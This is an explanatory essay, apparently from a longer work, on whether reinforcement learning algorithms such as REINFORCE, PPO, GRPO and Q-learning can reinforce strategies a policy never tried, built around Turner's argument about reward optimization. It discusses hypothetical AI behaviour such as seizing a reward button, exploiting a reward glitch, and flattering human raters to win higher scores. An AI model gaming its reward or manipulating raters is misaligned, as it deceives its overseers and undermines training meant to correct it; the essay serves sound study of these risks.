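# Which reinforcement learning algorithms reinforce only behavior that was tried

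## The argument that training cannot reinforce what never happened

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a score for the results. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), as learning which action to take in each situation to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play board and video games, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training language models.

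In reinforcement learning, a learner meets a situation and takes an action. A new situation follows, sometimes with a reward, which is a number. The policy is the trained function that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In modern systems it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. For example, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, AlphaStar, uses a deep neural network that takes in a list of units and their properties and outputs the instructions that make up an action (DeepMind, 2019). A trajectory is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, such as one game from start to finish.

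Rewards often come late. A StarCraft player makes many choices before finding out who won, and it's hard to tell which of them mattered. Many algorithms therefore also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, either from a situation or from a particular action in it. These value estimates can be wrong. A critic that rates actions will also produce an estimate for any action, including one that has never been tried.

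Hester and Stone distinguish model-free methods, which update their estimates directly from experience, from model-based methods, which first use experience to learn a model of the environment and then make their updates by planning over the model. Sutton and Barto use a pair of dice to illustrate two kinds of model. One lists every possible sum with its probability, and the other produces sums at random with the right frequencies. Both can generate hypothetical experience. Here, a world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action, including the reward, and an imagined trajectory is one that a world model produces. Many update rules work equally well on real and imagined trajectories.

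### The premises

People who worry about advanced AI often worry about extreme strategies: courses of action far from ordinary behavior that would score very high on the reward signal. A system might, say, take control of whatever mechanism issues its rewards. The sampled-behavior argument is a reason to worry less. It goes like this:

1. Training computes its updates from trajectories that occurred.
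2. An extreme strategy is so improbable under the policy that it will not occur in training.
3. Nothing else in training gives the strategy credit.
4. So training does not reinforce it, and the system is unlikely to learn it.

Alex Turner made a version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He wrote that any AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real agents will not explore that way. For the same reason, he argued, their training won't lead them to explore tampering with their reward.

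Turner, an AI alignment researcher, also gives a more exact example, in which a glitch in StarCraft would give AlphaStar a reward of one million for performing a certain sequence of 300 precise actions. This is more than any ordinary victory could earn, so the policy with the highest possible training score is one that triggers the glitch. Turner claims that training would never find that policy in any realistic amount of time. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, works on the data that earlier versions of the policy collected by playing, so it makes no update on things that did not happen.

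Turner was disputing someone's claim that trained agents must maximize reward at least in the situations they trained on, because training selects for that. He thought the claim plainly false. Agents trained on video games still die in them and miss tricks that experts know. The glitch is an extreme case of the same kind of failure.

Turner gave no figure for how improbable the sequence is, and its length alone tells us little unless we know how likely the policy already is to take each correct action. If the policy gave each of the 300 correct actions a probability of one half, the whole sequence would come up about once in 10^90 attempts. At 90 percent per action, it would come up about once in 50 trillion attempts, and at 99 percent, about once in twenty.

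A policy can also acquire inclinations without exploring. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main technical paper on AlphaStar, the developers trained the network to predict the actions in a public collection of human games before they used reinforcement learning. Those games could have included a glitch that human players knew and used, in which case the second premise would have been false before reinforcement learning began. The argument is strongest for a long, strange strategy that resembles nothing in the starting data.

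Turner suspected that the chance of hitting the glitch would fall during training. As training reinforces ordinary strategies, the policy concentrates on them, and the probability of reaching the glitch might shrink exponentially, though he added that he hadn't checked the math. If the chance instead stayed the same in every game, enough games would make a hit nearly certain, however small the chance was.

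The math works if we grant him the assumption. Let *p* be the chance of a hit in the first game, and suppose each further game multiplies the chance by *r*, a number slightly below one. The probability of ever hitting the glitch is then at most *p* + *pr* + *pr*² + …, or *p*/(1 − *r*). With *p* at one in 50 trillion and *r* at 0.9999, that is about one in five billion, even over infinitely many games. But if something keeps the chance from falling below a fixed minimum, the sum grows without limit and no longer bounds the probability. Designers often add something of the kind, because a policy that stops exploring also stops improving. Oliver Sourbut, in the comments on Turner's essay, remarked that doing enough exploration is about half the point of these algorithms. Still, a guarantee of finding the glitch that holds only after 10^90 games does not contradict Turner's claim, which was about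 realistic amounts of time.

Sourbut also stated the argument more carefully than most. In his version, an action that has never been tried cannot be reinforced by a policy gradient that learns from samples and does no lookahead, "except as a side effect of generalisation". A policy gradient is an update that adjusts the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. The exception is needed because one network handles every situation with the same weights. An update that makes a robot more likely to pick up a can in the kitchen will probably also make it more likely to pick up a can in the garage, where it has never been. So "never tried" has to mean something like "never tried, and not much like anything that was". On that reading, the argument seems to hold for the exact sequence of 300 actions, but not for a general habit of looking for loopholes, because an agent can pick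 up that habit from small loopholes it did find.

### A separate claim about what agents value

The sampled-behavior argument is easy to confuse with the main thesis of Turner's essay, which is about motivation. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not in general produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

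Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognizing trash, reaching for it, and dropping it in the can. The robot might later work out that the button changes its weights. Turner asks why it would then want to seize the button, since its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, and thoughts about the button played no part in the behavior that led to the presses.

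Either claim could be true without the other. An agent might come to care about reward for its own sake and still never stumble on a 300-action sequence it has no reason to suspect exists. An agent with no interest in reward might trigger a glitch by accident, receive a very large update, and repeat the behavior from then on.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the best-known objection to Turner's thesis in the same comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will favor whatever performs better. He doubted that incomplete exploration could prevent this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden argued that they don't match when an AI learns from human ratings, because it can almost always do slightly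 better by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

If they are right, the motivational thesis is in trouble. The StarCraft glitch is unaffected, because flattering a rater takes no rare sequence of actions. It happens all the time in training, in small amounts, and training reinforces it in the ordinary way. The sampled-behavior argument offers no protection against misbehavior that is common. (Turner himself wrote in 2025 that he had underrated one route to reward-seeking, since language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.)

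In another exchange under the essay, Matthew Gray took a position between the two claims. He suggested that if a network already has some tendency to steer by reward, even a weak one, the gradient will strengthen it whenever it contributes to a rewarded action, without any new action having to occur. Gray accepted that the algorithm cannot reinforce actions the agent has never tried in the environment, but he distinguished tendencies from actions. That distinction seems right, and it limits the argument. The premises cover what training reinforces, but not everything a trained system might later do, because a tendency strengthened on ordinary tasks can produce new behavior when the situation changes.

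### How far the essay was meant to reach

In the original essay, Turner considered whether his two main claims depend on the choice of algorithm. The first is that reward works by making local changes to the network, and so does not express a goal. He thought this should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute such changes. He thought the second claim, that trained agents won't primarily value reward, might depend on the algorithm. He had started from model-free methods that train a policy directly and had considered only a few model-based setups. He expected the main lessons to carry over, but allowed that some algorithm might produce reward optimizers.

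The essay itself includes an algorithm that gives credit to things the agent has never done. Value iteration keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. In Turner's example, there is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough rounds, its value spreads back to the agent's present situation, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner answered that the theorems behind this result assume conditions that no real agent meets, such as trying everything.

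That answer works against the theorems, which guarantee that the agent will end up with the best possible policy. It defends the third premise less well, because an algorithm can lose that guarantee and still assign some credit, accurately or not, to actions it never tried.

Turner narrowed the essay twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying this was not true in general. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. On September 18, 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples.

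In a footnote to that restriction, he said he would expect to draw similar conclusions about model-based algorithms, with exceptions. He thought AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses by calculating expected reward over all the futures it can represent, would likely optimize reward. He did not expect the same from a tree search that explores possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches, though others dispute this for the game-playing program AlphaZero. He thought the key factor was probably the share of the computation that comes from search while the system is choosing what to do.

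It's a sensible guess about motivation, because a system that searches can act on a prediction without waiting for an update to strengthen the action. But run-time search is a poor guide to whether an algorithm reinforces untried behavior. An algorithm could simulate outcomes only during training, and the finished policy would look from the outside like any other network that reacts to its inputs. Model-free training can also produce a network that behaves a little like a planner. Critics of Turner's restriction point out that a plain policy gradient can train a network with a memory to detect from its recent rewards that the payoffs of two options have been swapped, and to change its choice with no further training.

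### Three questions for any algorithm

Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, said in the comments that he was reluctant to claim anything about reinforcement learning agents in general, because the term names a kind of problem and the methods for solving it are too diverse. For the same reason, the sampled-behavior argument has to be checked separately for each method. Whether it holds depends mostly on where candidate behaviors come from, whether the environment or a learned estimate scores them, and whether the learner must carry out a behavior before training can reinforce it.

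For AlphaStar, the candidates came first from human games and then from the program's own play. The outcome of each game supplied the score, with help from a critic. The AlphaStar paper describes the method as a policy gradient similar to "advantage actor-critic", a family of algorithms that trains a policy and a critic together. The games had to be played, but not necessarily by the current policy, because the developers stored experience and reused it after the network had changed. The argument requires only that somebody or something took the action, which can include a slightly older version of the program.

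In the standard setup for language models, as the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents it, the model writes completions to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the first model based on the scores. The scores are learned estimates and can be badly wrong, but they are given only to completions the model actually wrote. A mistaken score can therefore reinforce bad behavior only after the model has produced it.

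The first premise holds, at least indirectly, for all the methods compared here. They all gather trajectories by acting, and even the model-based learners that Hester and Stone describe learn their models from experience. Whether the second premise holds depends mostly on the task and the policy's initial behavior. Whether the third premise holds, that nothing else in training gives the extreme strategy credit, depends on the algorithm. It holds, apart from generalization, if updates use only the results of sampled actions. But training can reinforce the strategy before it has ever happened if a critic rates actions that were never taken and the learner trains toward the best rating, or if a world model predicts a large reward at the end of an imagined trajectory. The prediction behind that credit may be quite wrong, since the data don't cover those cases.

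## Policy gradients that learn from sampled actions: REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

The premise that nothing else in training gives an untried strategy credit holds most plainly for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient. The program runs its current policy, records the trajectories, and adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring trajectories become more likely. REINFORCE is a score-function policy gradient, which means that it raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to how well that action turned out. PPO and GRPO, two later algorithms common in language-model training, rest on the same calculation. (Policy gradients that follow a critic's estimates do not.)

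Stanford CS 224R's *Policy Gradients*, a set of lecture slides, derives the update in a few lines. Let *p*(τ) be the probability that the policy produces the trajectory τ, and *R*(τ) the total reward along it. Training tries to maximize the expected reward, a sum over every possible trajectory:

*J* = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ)

Changing the weights changes how likely each trajectory is, but not what it pays. The gradient is therefore

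∇*J* = Σ *R*(τ) ∇*p*(τ)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many trajectories. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, so the same gradient equals

∇*J* = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ)

This is now an average, weighted by how often the policy produces each trajectory. A program can estimate it by running the policy a number of times and averaging *R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ) over the results. The term log *p*(τ) splits into the log-probabilities of the policy's own actions and the log-probabilities of the environment's responses. The responses don't depend on the weights, so they drop out, and each trajectory contributes

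*R*(τ) × Σ ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over the actions in that trajectory.

The reward appears here only as *R*(τ), a number measured on a sampled trajectory. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so it gives no information about what the policy would have earned with other actions.

The exact sum includes Turner's StarCraft glitch. If the policy hits the glitch once in 50 trillion games and the reward is one million, its weight in the sum is about one fifty-millionth. An estimate from actual games leaves the glitch out unless one of those games contains it. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because it would greatly overweight the glitch on the one occasion in 50 trillion games when it occurred.

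The Stanford slides give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. In one batch of attempts, it falls backward, falls forward, stands still, takes a small step before falling backward, and takes a large step back followed by small steps forward. The update reinforces falling forward. It doesn't reinforce running, which would score much better, because the humanoid didn't run in any of the attempts.

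The slides describe two standard ways to reduce the noise in this estimate. One is to credit an action only with the rewards that came after it. The other is to subtract a baseline *b*, such as the average reward, so that below-average behavior becomes less likely. Subtracting *b* doesn't bias the estimate, because the average of *b* ∇log *p*(τ) is *b* times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the baseline.

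### Untried actions move too

It's tempting to conclude that the update leaves untried actions alone. It can't, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

A policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions usually gives each action a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, write out the gradient for a language model, where the actions are tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds its answer. If we treat the logits as numbers that training can adjust independently, one update changes the logit of action *b* by

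(step size) × (advantage) × (1 if the policy sampled *b*, otherwise 0, minus *b*'s probability)

For example, a policy might choose among four actions, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. If it samples A and gets an advantage of −1, an update with step size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.30 and raises the logits of B, C and D by 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the resulting probabilities for this case and two others.

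| Action | Before | After sampling A, advantage −1 | After sampling B, advantage −1 | After sampling A, advantage +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.068 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Policy gradients can also make untried actions more likely, so it is not quite right to say that they reinforce only what the policy tried. After A does badly, D becomes 16 percent more likely, even though the policy never took D. This change depends on how A or B turned out and how likely D already was, but not on D's own reward. If that reward were one million, the table would be the same.

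If the policy then samples D and gets an advantage of +5, D's logit rises by 4.95 and its probability jumps from 1 percent to about 90 percent. (A step size of 1 is unrealistically large, but the contrast is real.)

Over many samples, the changes to the logits of actions that weren't sampled mostly cancel. When the baseline equals the policy's expected reward, the average change in an action's logit is the step size times the action's probability times its true advantage. An action the policy takes one time in a billion therefore gets, on average, a billionth of the change that the same advantage would give an action it always took. A large reward can make up for the low probability in that average, but in practice the reward has an effect only on the rare occasions when the policy takes the action.

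The same formula explains why these updates favor what is already likely. Peng and colleagues point out that the policy samples its top candidate most often, so that candidate gets the most reinforcement when answers are right. A penalty flattens the distribution only when it falls on the top candidate. When the policy samples a less likely token and does badly, a disproportionate share of the probability that token loses goes to the top candidate, as in the table, where B fails and A rises to 0.877.

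### What PPO and GRPO add

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) can take several steps on one batch of data, while plain REINFORCE needs new trajectories after each step. The policy changes during these steps, so PPO divides each sampled action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It multiplies this ratio by the action's advantage to get the action's contribution to the objective. PPO also clips the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. With that range, once a good action has become 20 percent more likely than when it was sampled, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective until the next batch. The same applies to making a bad action less likely once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

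This weakens the effect of a single lucky discovery. If the limit held exactly, D would need 22 rounds of reinforcement to go from 1 percent to 50 percent, and at first the policy would rarely take it. (The limit isn't exact, because one large step can overshoot it.)

But PPO clips each action separately, and small changes multiply over a long sequence. Suppose the policy takes each of the 300 actions that trigger the glitch with probability 0.9, and by luck it completes the sequence. Raising each probability to 0.99 stays within the clipping range, but would raise the chance of the whole sequence from one in 50 trillion to one in twenty.

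PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic that rates situations, not actions. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is the reward it earned, plus the critic's value for the situation that followed, minus the critic's value for the situation before. The critic can overrate the situation that followed, and PPO will then reinforce an action that only looks good, but it will still be an action the policy took. PPO never uses the critic to compare the chosen action with the alternatives, so an inflated estimate for an untried action cannot affect the update.

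Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes PPO's critic. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, call it the de facto standard for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a language model's answer is correct. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and GRPO clips the probability ratios as PPO does.

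If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may still change the weights, but this penalty doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of extreme rewards. If one answer in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is about 2.65, and it would be the same if that answer earned one million. GRPO reinforces an answer with a huge reward no more strongly than an ordinary success that is equally rare within its group. Extreme rewards therefore matter less than the sampled-behavior argument assumes, though a strategy that keeps beating the rest of its group will still become more common.

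GRPO cancels some of the updates to actions that were never tried. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why for a single choice among possible answers. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the updates to the logit of any unsampled answer also sum to zero. The probability of an unsampled answer can still change when other logits change, but the probabilities of all unsampled answers change by the same factor. The cancellation is less exact within a long answer, because different samples soon reach different states.

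### Tasks the base model never solves

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when the successful behavior never occurs. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the center to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the center has ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model got a reward only for a correct path, and it never produced one.

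They tried four methods: a variant of GRPO, two methods that score the intermediate steps of an answer, and one that encourages the model to get at least one of several attempts right. Each run had a limit of 1,000 iterations or 24 hours, with extra training for the slower methods. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four succeeded on an easy version with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20 percent of the time before training.

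Scoring the intermediate steps didn't help, although it is supposed to provide a signal before the first complete success. Both methods score a step by whether continuing from there leads to a correct answer more often than before, so if no continuation ever succeeds, every step gets the same score.

Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to write the continuations. One solved the hard graphs about 65 percent of the time and the other about 85 percent. The steps now got non-zero scores roughly half the time or more, but the model being trained still failed, often filling its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too unlike the one in training. So a signal about the steps a model takes isn't always enough for it to learn, since that signal can be a bad guide to what it should do next.

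The ordinary algorithm eventually learned the hard task too when the training data included an equal share of easier graphs, which had five branches of five nodes. Presumably, searching the smaller graphs changed what the model tried on the larger ones. Some easy graphs did not help. After training on graphs with two branches, the model tended to explore only two branches of the hard ones. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

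The experiment used one small model and one puzzle, so the exact threshold won't apply to other models and tasks. But the result is what we would expect from the update rule, because the reward for success can't reinforce successful behavior that the model never samples. Something else has to change what the model samples first.

When every answer to a question failed, Tang and colleagues used the prompt to tell the model which wrong answers it had given and let it try again, with a reminder to be brief if the earlier attempts had run too long. Correct answers from the second round replaced some of the failures in the update. For Qwen3-8B-Base, this beat ordinary GRPO by about 5 percentage points on single attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The hint doesn't contain a solution, but it makes the model more likely to produce a correct one, which GRPO can then reinforce.

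### How training narrows what the model samples

Studies of language models partly support Turner's guess that the chance of hitting his glitch would fall during training.

Peng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the most likely tokens while two models were trained on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, the models increasingly sampled their most likely token. Training only on correct answers strengthened this effect, while training only on incorrect answers slowed it but did not stop it.

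The same paper includes a toy problem with four actions and three moves, in which six sequences earn a reward. GRPO settled on one of the six. A bonus for spreading probability over more actions recovered all six, but accuracy fell to 48 percent because the bonus also favored useless actions. The paper's own method kept all six sequences at full accuracy. It shares the reinforcement for a correct answer among the most likely alternatives to each sampled token, so it directly reinforces tokens the model didn't sample, but only ones that already had a relatively high probability.

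In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn trace part of the narrowing to the baseline, which is the critic's estimate of the reward. They imagine a model that can mention a wedding for a reward of 1 or a party for 0.5, starting with even odds. A wedding raises the estimate to 1, so the next party falls short of it and becomes less likely. That party lowers the estimate to 0.5, so the next wedding exceeds it and becomes more likely. The probability of "wedding" goes from 50 percent to 88 percent in four samples, and it will approach certainty as the cycle continues.

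They then add a third option, a party at a particular restaurant, which pays 2. Training may never find this option because it keeps discouraging parties in general. A commenter objected that the shifting baseline isn't the real cause, since updating only on the options seen so far produces the same collapse if exploration is poor. The objection is sound, because a steady baseline would not make the policy try the restaurant either.

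Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured the narrowing on standard test questions. They gave language models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each question, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a question as solved if at least one attempt passed. Their main comparison covers 3,404 questions in mathematics, coding, logic and factual knowledge. One version of ProRL, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 36 questions that the base model had not solved, and failed on 163 that the base model had. A second version gained 48 and lost 175.

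These losses came with large gains in reliability. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, the base model answered 12 percent correctly on the first attempt and ProRL answered 96 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On a task about counting legs, the base model answered 4 percent correctly on the first attempt and ProRL answered 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 percent and ProRL only 30 percent. The net loss was much smaller in larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23.

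The base model may have had some chance of solving the 48 new questions, despite failing in every sample. As Wu and colleagues note, a softmax gives every token some probability, so every permitted answer of finite length has some too. Even 8,192 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of about one in 2,700. The lost solutions may also still be possible, even though they no longer appear in the sample.

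In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in an answer at which solutions disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A computer can list every valid solution, so they could measure the fraction a model found in 320 attempts per problem.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO found 9.7 percent of the solutions at the start, 33.7 percent after 50 training steps, and 11.1 percent by step 275. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.1 percent to 5.1 percent and then 28.5 percent. The early rise in solutions found matters for Turner's guess, because the chance of producing a rare solution evidently doesn't have to fall from the beginning. Fewer than 3 percent of the base model's answers had the right format, and training at first made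 the model better at writing valid answers of any kind. The model narrowed to a few solutions only later.

Most of the narrowing happened at the start of the solution. Between the early and late checkpoints, the PPO model lost 16 times as much probability per token before the first arithmetic operation as after it. For a separate model trained with GRPO, the ratio was 11. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation for solutions the late PPO model rarely began, its completion rate rose from 1.8 percent to 21.2 percent. The early model completed 11.3 percent with the same kind of help, so training had improved the model's ability to finish solutions that it now rarely began.

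This makes the sampled-behavior argument stronger during training and weaker afterward. During training, a policy that no longer takes the first step will not discover what follows it, however large the reward. After training, a user's prompt or an unusual situation might supply that step, and the policy may still be able to continue from there.

### What zero successes in eight attempts can tell us

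Ye and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the idea that reinforcement learning needs a success to start from. They followed 3,795 problems on which a model had failed in all eight of its initial attempts. As training went on, the share of these problems that the model had solved at least once rose to about 65 percent.

The model could probably already solve some of the problems that it failed in its first eight attempts. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail eight times in a row about 66 percent of the time, and one that solves it 1 percent of the time will do so about 92 percent of the time. Eight failures don't rule out even a 30 percent success rate with much confidence. The standard runs in the study make six passes over the training problems with eight answers each, so each problem gets 40 more attempts after the first eight. Even without any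 learning, a model with a 5 percent success rate on a problem has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in those 40 attempts.

The 65 percent figure is cumulative, so extra attempts alone would raise it, and Ye and colleagues don't report how an untrained model does with the same number of attempts. They do report that average accuracy on these problems reached about 49 percent. If that is an ordinary average, extra attempts can't explain it, and the model did improve.

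Their training also didn't depend on a first correct answer. It rewarded each answer for how many others in its group agreed with it, not for being correct, and the update adjusted only the reasoning before the answer. Eight wrong answers can therefore produce a signal if some are more common than others. Better reasoning on some problems can also carry over to others. Prakash and Buvanesh's model had neither advantage when trained only on the hard graphs, because every attempt earned zero and there were no easier graphs to learn from.

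Training on filtered samples has the same limits as a policy gradient. The model writes many answers, a checker discards the failures, and training makes the remaining answers more likely. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analyze a version in which the model keeps trying until it succeeds and is then updated with REINFORCE on that success. If the success rate is *s*, this takes 1/*s* attempts on average. An untried solution can be reached in principle, but at a success rate of one in 50 trillion, the first update takes an average of 50 trillion attempts.

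Barzilai and colleagues also show why some long solutions are much easier to find than others. Training reinforces an intermediate step if taking it makes eventual success more likely than not taking it. If every correct step helps in this way, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. Without that advantage from partial progress, learning can take exponentially long, and with a poor base model training may even settle on the wrong steps. Partial progress brings no advantage in Turner's glitch, where 299 correct actions earn no reward. If an extreme strategy earned some reward at every stage, its length would do far less to prevent training from finding it.

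With score-function policy gradients, whether a behavior is sampled, and so can be reinforced, depends on its probability and the number of samples. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, each on 128 questions with eight answers per question, for about 10 million answers in all. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per answer will appear about ten times. A behavior with a chance of one in 50 trillion per answer has about one chance in five million of appearing during the run. These figures assume fixed probabilities, but training changes them. Shared weights and exploration bonuses can make a rare behavior more likely, while the narrowing that Zhou and Li measured can make it less likely. The size of the behavior's own reward has no effect until the policy first produces the behavior.

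## Q-learning and its maximum over untried actions

Q-learning estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each situation, including actions the learner has never taken. It uses the highest of these estimates, called Q-values, in its updates. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in 1989. It needs no separate policy network, because the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random actions to keep exploring.

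The data are single steps, each with a situation *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. Each step updates one Q-value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The expression in square brackets is the target. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward it. The discount γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum runs over every action *a*′ available in the next situation.

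Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with three actions, whose Q-values are 1, 5 and 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learning target is 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3, even if the agent had never tried the action rated 7. If the maximum covered only the other two actions, the target would be 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5.

Q-learning updates an action's value only from data on that action, but the credit the action receives can come from the estimated value of a later action that has never been tried.

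This is a form of bootstrapping, which means training an estimate toward a target that contains another of the learner's estimates. Q-learning can learn from steps taken by an old version of the learner, another program or a person. It doesn't need PPO's correction for data from an older policy, because its target doesn't depend on what the learner did next. Deep Q-networks (DQN), the best-known version with a neural network, store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it.

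### The value of an action nobody has tried

In a small problem, the learner can keep its Q-values in a table, where an untried action keeps whatever value the designer gave it at the start. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves that, when the data are fixed, Q-learning with such a table converges to the optimal Q-values for a slightly different problem. In that problem, every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value.

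If the initial values are all 0 and the real rewards are positive, untried actions never win the maximum. If the initial values are all 100 and the real rewards are small, untried actions win everywhere. Either way, the maximum includes an assumption that the designer made before there were any data. (Some designers choose high initial values on purpose, to make the learner explore.)

A neural network has no such default. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that the network extrapolates from the actions in the data and can assign arbitrarily high values to actions that aren't in the data. Fujimoto and his coauthors call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

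They show how it can happen in a world with two rooms and two actions, X and Y. Taking X in the first room gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second room. Taking Y in the second room gives no reward and leads back to the first. The data contain one example of each, and together these form the best possible behavior. The learner uses an older method rather than a neural network, and estimates an action's value from situations where the data include that action. With a discount of 0.9, it correctly values X in the first room at about 5.3 and Y in the second at about 4.7. But the data include X only in the first room, so the learner gives X the same value of 5.3 in the second room, where X gives no reward. It therefore chooses X in both rooms, which is wrong in the second.

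### Why the maximum picks out errors

Extrapolation could underestimate an untried action's value as easily as overestimate it, but taking a maximum favors the estimates that are too high.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 1.5, and the highest of 100 would average about 2.5. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. The gap grows with the size of the errors.

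Overestimation can occur even when every action has been tried, because random rewards can make the estimates of familiar actions noisy too. *Double Q-learning* (Hasselt, 2010) found that Q-learning performed very poorly in some random environments for this reason. But untried actions tend to have the largest errors. Suppose nine of the ten actions are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, while the tenth is untried and still has errors of standard deviation 1. The untried action will have the highest estimate about 44 percent of the time. When it does, its estimate will average about 0.9, although its true value is 0.

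Bootstrapping then carries the error backward. An overrated action raises the target for the action that led to it, which in turn raises the target for the action before that. In a simple chain where every situation has ten worthless actions, whose estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, each step back adds about 1.5 to the overestimate. With a discount of 0.99, the best action ten steps before the end will appear to be worth about 15, and the overestimate approaches 154 far enough back.

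In a neural network the error can also compound, as Fakoor and his coauthors describe. An inflated target raises the value of an action in the data. Because the network's weights are shared, this can also raise its values for similar actions that are not in the data. The maximum is then taken over those higher values, so the next target is higher still. Gulcehre and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can in such cases push the values toward infinity.

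Hasselt's double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to supply its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, overestimating an action in the first set doesn't make overestimating it in the second more likely. In the example with ten worthless actions, the average estimate of the chosen action falls from 1.5 to 0.

The method can also underestimate. If one of the ten actions is really worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, errors in the first set mean that the method picks the best action only about a third of the time. The second set then gives an average value of about a third, although the best action is worth 1. *Maxmin Q-learning*, a later paper on controlling this bias, describes underestimation as the intended effect of the double estimator.

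Double Q-learning protects less well against extrapolation error. It relies on the two networks making independent errors, but networks trained on the same data lack examples of the same actions. If both overestimate the same untried action, one will select it and the other will also assign it an inflated value. More than a decade after Hasselt's paper, *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

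### Learning from one's own mistakes, and from someone else's data

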